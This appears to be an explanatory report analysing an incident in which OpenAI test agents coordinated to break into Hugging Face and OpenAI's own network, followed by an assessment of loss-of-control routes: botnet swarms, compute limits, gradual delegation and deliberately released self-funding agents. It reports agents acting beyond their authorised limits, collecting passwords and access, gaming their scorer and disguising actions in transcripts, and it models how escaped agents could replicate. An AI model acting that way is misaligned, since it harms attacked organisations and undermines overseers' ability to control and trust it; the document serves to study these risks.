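| July 13–19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | OpenAI received a security alert on July 19 and began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and disclosed this publicly |

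The agents acted outside their limits. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only one particular flaw in each test program, and some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. Some refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in.

People could stop the agents, but they were slow to do so. The alert came 68 days after the first message. OpenAI believes its monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running the system on these tests. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

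The agents probably couldn't have kept going without human help. They could set up a new message board on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service only because OpenAI had started a new round of tests. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the attack shrank. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts about 17,600 recorded actions before Hugging Face shut the agents out.

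Most of the agents' effort also went towards tricking the program that scored them, an aim that would have ended with the test. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The attack didn't improve their scores. However, OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is more worrying for lasting control, because access is useful for almost any later aim.

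The evidence that people could stop the agents is weaker for the last week than for the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's response, so the evidence for that part comes only from OpenAI. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the agents' transcripts, and Wijk called its analysis "very credulous".

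In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the agents disguised some of their actions. These were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But anyone deciding whether to shut agents down depends on the same records.

### Other incidents, and how close they came

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Meta reported a similar case in early August. In these cases too, models acted outside their limits, but the newspaper's brief account doesn't explain how the breaches ended or whether the models could have continued by themselves.

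People still directed the development of these models. OpenAI's staff chose the internal model's training, tests and safeguards, and OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to those choices. For example, it had trained some agents to work together, and it believes that agents meant to work alone learned to do the same. Anthropic had found no area of its research where AI did the whole job without people. The incidents therefore show that models designed under human direction can break out and attack strangers.

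They don't show that it can produce a lasting loss of control. For that, the agents would have had to find computers that nobody could switch off, and keep enough of them to survive a determined effort to remove the agents. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one. A more capable group of agents might hide its activity better or finish before anyone noticed.

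METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. As far as anyone knows, people stayed in control after all of them. If each incident had the same independent chance *q* of becoming a lasting loss, then:

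chance of no lasting loss in 44 incidents = (1 − q)⁴⁴

If *q* is 1%, the chance of a clean record over 44 incidents is 64%. Even if *q* is 6.6%, the chance is 5%, so a clean record can't rule out a risk of several percent per incident. The real risk so far was probably much lower, because an agent that fakes a test result is far from escaping human control permanently. But we can't infer from the record how safe the next 44 incidents will be if the models are more capable.

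According to The Korea Times, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that current systems had some of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that could enable a loss of control. The report, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) repeated this judgement in July in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They added that tests were finding early versions of particular abilities in AI systems, such as the ability to copy themselves and resist shutdown. They relied on the Safety Report for the overall judgement, so theirs is not an independent assessment.

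Both documents use evidence from before details of the Hugging Face attack became public. In August, OpenAI went further and wrote that today's models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It may have meant incidents like its own, which people ended. The attack is good evidence that agents have become better at breaking in and coordinating, but little evidence that they could already support themselves.

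### Amodei's warning about the internet

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker has infected and controls remotely. He thought that it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his reasoning, which has three parts:

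1. The Hugging Face agents did little damage, but they attacked targets that nobody had given them and sacrificed themselves for the group.
2. AI capabilities are improving at an accelerating rate.
3. A more capable swarm with similar misalignment could therefore cause a catastrophe.

Control could be lost this way without AI leading the design of AI, but only if models keep improving, as they are now doing under human direction, and developers leave the misalignment unsolved. Amodei believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent them on alignment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

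The six to twelve months run from March to September 2027. Amodei gave few details of how the takeover would happen. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, points out that OpenAI had switched off safety filters for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same kind of test. This finding is less reassuring about people who run a model themselves without such protections.

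Vishal Misra pointed to the internet's design as well as the variety of its equipment and software. Its builders meant it to survive the loss of any part, and he told CBS News that this design works whether the attacker is a person or a model.

This is a strong argument against a takeover of the entire internet, but a weaker one against a takeover of a large part of it. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a worldwide effect. Variety also gives less protection against malware that adapts to each machine, like the Toronto worm, than against malware with fixed instructions.

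**Compute.** John Thickstun objected that agents would need large numbers of chips, which are scarce and subject to export restrictions. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because the infected devices do simple work, but a swarm of AI agents also has to run AI models. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company can cut off an attacker who uses its model, and an attacker who downloads an open model still has to pay for compute.

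For a rough idea of the cost, suppose each agent needs its own AI chip, at $2 an hour. Seven hundred agents would cost about $34,000 a day, which a criminal group might afford for a short attack. A million agents would cost $48 million a day. Sharing chips among many agents would lower the cost, but using the largest models would raise it because they need several chips at once.

A swarm could steal computing power, as the Toronto worm did, instead of renting it. But it would have to find machines with suitable chips, and most routers, phones and office computers can't run a powerful model. Owners of large data centres would also probably notice someone else using their chips. The compute limit therefore makes a lasting, worldwide swarm of highly capable agents unlikely in the near future, but smaller swarms and short attacks remain possible.

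**Industrial disaster.** Moshe Vardi of Rice University thinks people are worrying about the wrong event. "It doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster," he told CBS News. He is more concerned about an industrial accident caused by an AI system that carries out an instruction too literally. An AI told to test a system's security, for instance, might do so by breaking the system.

Vardi's scenario is more plausible than Amodei's because it requires only one badly protected factory or power station, and the agents don't have to survive afterwards. People could switch the system off and still be too late to prevent deaths. That would be worse than a containment failure because nobody could repair the damage. The scenario is a good reason to worry about human-designed AI, but people would still be in control of it.

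If a botnet of AI agents kept spreading and nobody had a realistic way to remove it, people would have lost control of those agents, though not of any other AI system, even if the botnet did less harm. Whether this refutes the optimist depends on how much AI has to escape before "control of AI" is lost. An optimist who means control over society's future could accept that such a botnet might exist and still keep the claim.

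### Whether AI-led design would remove the compute limit

AI-led design would probably loosen the compute limit without removing it. Better software lets a model of the same ability run on fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model needs eight chips today. If that number falls threefold a year, the model will fit on one chip in a little under two years. If AI-led design raised the rate to tenfold a year, that would take about 11 months. These rates resemble published estimates for training, and the compute needed to run a model may fall more slowly.

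People are already making models more efficient, so the hardware limit will weaken even without AI that designs AI. Better software doesn't produce chips, so an AI better than any person at designing models would still have to rent, steal or build the hardware to run a large swarm.

The limit also applies mainly to AI that has escaped. An automated researcher inside an AI company would already have access to thousands of chips, because the company would want it to use them. Thickstun said agents would need human help to get much more compute. Companies may provide that help willingly, as long as the AI seems to be doing what they asked.

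### Handing over decisions until nobody can take them back

AI doesn't have to break out of anything if people put it in charge. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out this route in five steps, using driving as an example of a job that people may soon stop doing:

1. AI becomes much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give it most of the decisions where competence matters.
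3. AI can also take decisions that nobody gave it, because it is good enough to manipulate the situation.
4. Once AI makes most decisions, people have lost control of the future.
5. That future will be bad by human standards.

The main counterargument, which AI Impacts also gives, is that people already have software that far outperforms them at particular tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. A driver who lets a navigation app choose the route still chooses the destination. This is a good objection to the fourth step, because the number of decisions AI makes matters less than whether people can overrule it and would know when to do so.

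Cotra offers an analogy for why they might not know. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many adults apply, and the child can't tell which ones are dishonest because all of them can give a good interview. The child can legally dismiss the manager but may never see a reason to.

This route less clearly avoids AI-led design. An AI that was much better than people at nearly all decisions would presumably be better at AI research too, and companies would have good reason to use it there. The handover and AI-led design would then happen together. But AI Impacts notes that the argument may also hold if AI is only cheaper or faster than people. A bank might let AI approve loans because it costs a hundredth as much, even if its judgement is slightly worse. AI of that kind could take over much of the economy while people still led the design of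 new models.

Sienicki and Sienicki provide a useful test for when delegation to AI becomes a loss of control. People who delegate may still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement, so delegation alone isn't a loss of control. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

People could lose the ability to take over from AI without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose 100 people know how to run an electricity grid by hand, and the company needs at least 30 of them in an emergency. It hands the work to AI and stops replacing staff, and a fifth of those who remain leave each year. After five years, 33 are left. After six years, there are 26, too few to keep the grid running if the AI were switched off. Control isn't lost yet, because the company could still train new people, but that would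 take years, and the AI would have to keep working properly in the meantime.

In this case, people keep widening the AI's limits and keep it running, so it never acts outside those limits or needs to survive without human help. A regulator who watched only for escapes would miss the problem.

Nuclear weapons show how much human control depends on what people choose to hand over to AI. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not then cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems had strict safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* reports their warning that this could change if governments made AI part of the chain of decisions. That AI would not need to be more capable than today's.

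A gradual loss of control is therefore possible without AI designing AI, but it would take many decisions over many years, and people could reverse most of them along the way. It is more likely if keeping people in charge is a competitive disadvantage. A bank that insisted on human loan officers might lose customers to one that didn't, even if both banks would prefer that people made the decisions.

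### Releasing autonomous agents on purpose

People might also give up control deliberately. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could release a highly autonomous system and let it run. They cite two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can already pursue goals with a high degree of independence and earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. They also report credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace.

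An agent that earned enough money to cover its own costs could rent chips and so get around Thickstun's limit without stealing anything. It could then spread by copying itself, without designing a successor.

Whether such agents would spread depends on how much they earn and how quickly people remove them:

new copies per agent = daily profit × days before removal ÷ cost of starting a copy

Suppose an agent earns $60 a day, spends $48 of it on a chip and saves the other $12. Starting another copy costs $240. If people remove each agent after 10 days on average, it saves enough for only half a copy, and the population dies out. If removal takes 40 days, the same agents each save enough for two copies, and the population grows. Growth would eventually slow, because more agents would compete for the same work and chips.

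The 40-day figure may be too low for agents that try to hide, given that OpenAI took 68 days to stop agents on its own computers. But a company that rents out chips can close an account as soon as it finds a reason to, and agents that need paying customers risk being reported by them. Surviving a worldwide effort to remove them would also be much harder for agents than earning enough to last a few weeks.

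Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best private ones by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks. If the same gap applies to hacking, then by the summer of 2027 anyone could download a model that hacks as well as the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Developers can't recall a model's weights once they have published them, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

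Deliberate release is the most direct challenge to the claim that losing control requires AI-led design, because it needs only a capable model that people built, someone willing to release it, and a slow response. Nobody has shown that today's agents could survive such a response, so this route is unproven. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to identify agents and trace their actions, which would make removal faster. This would help more with agents whose owners cooperate than with those whose owners want them to be impossible to stop.
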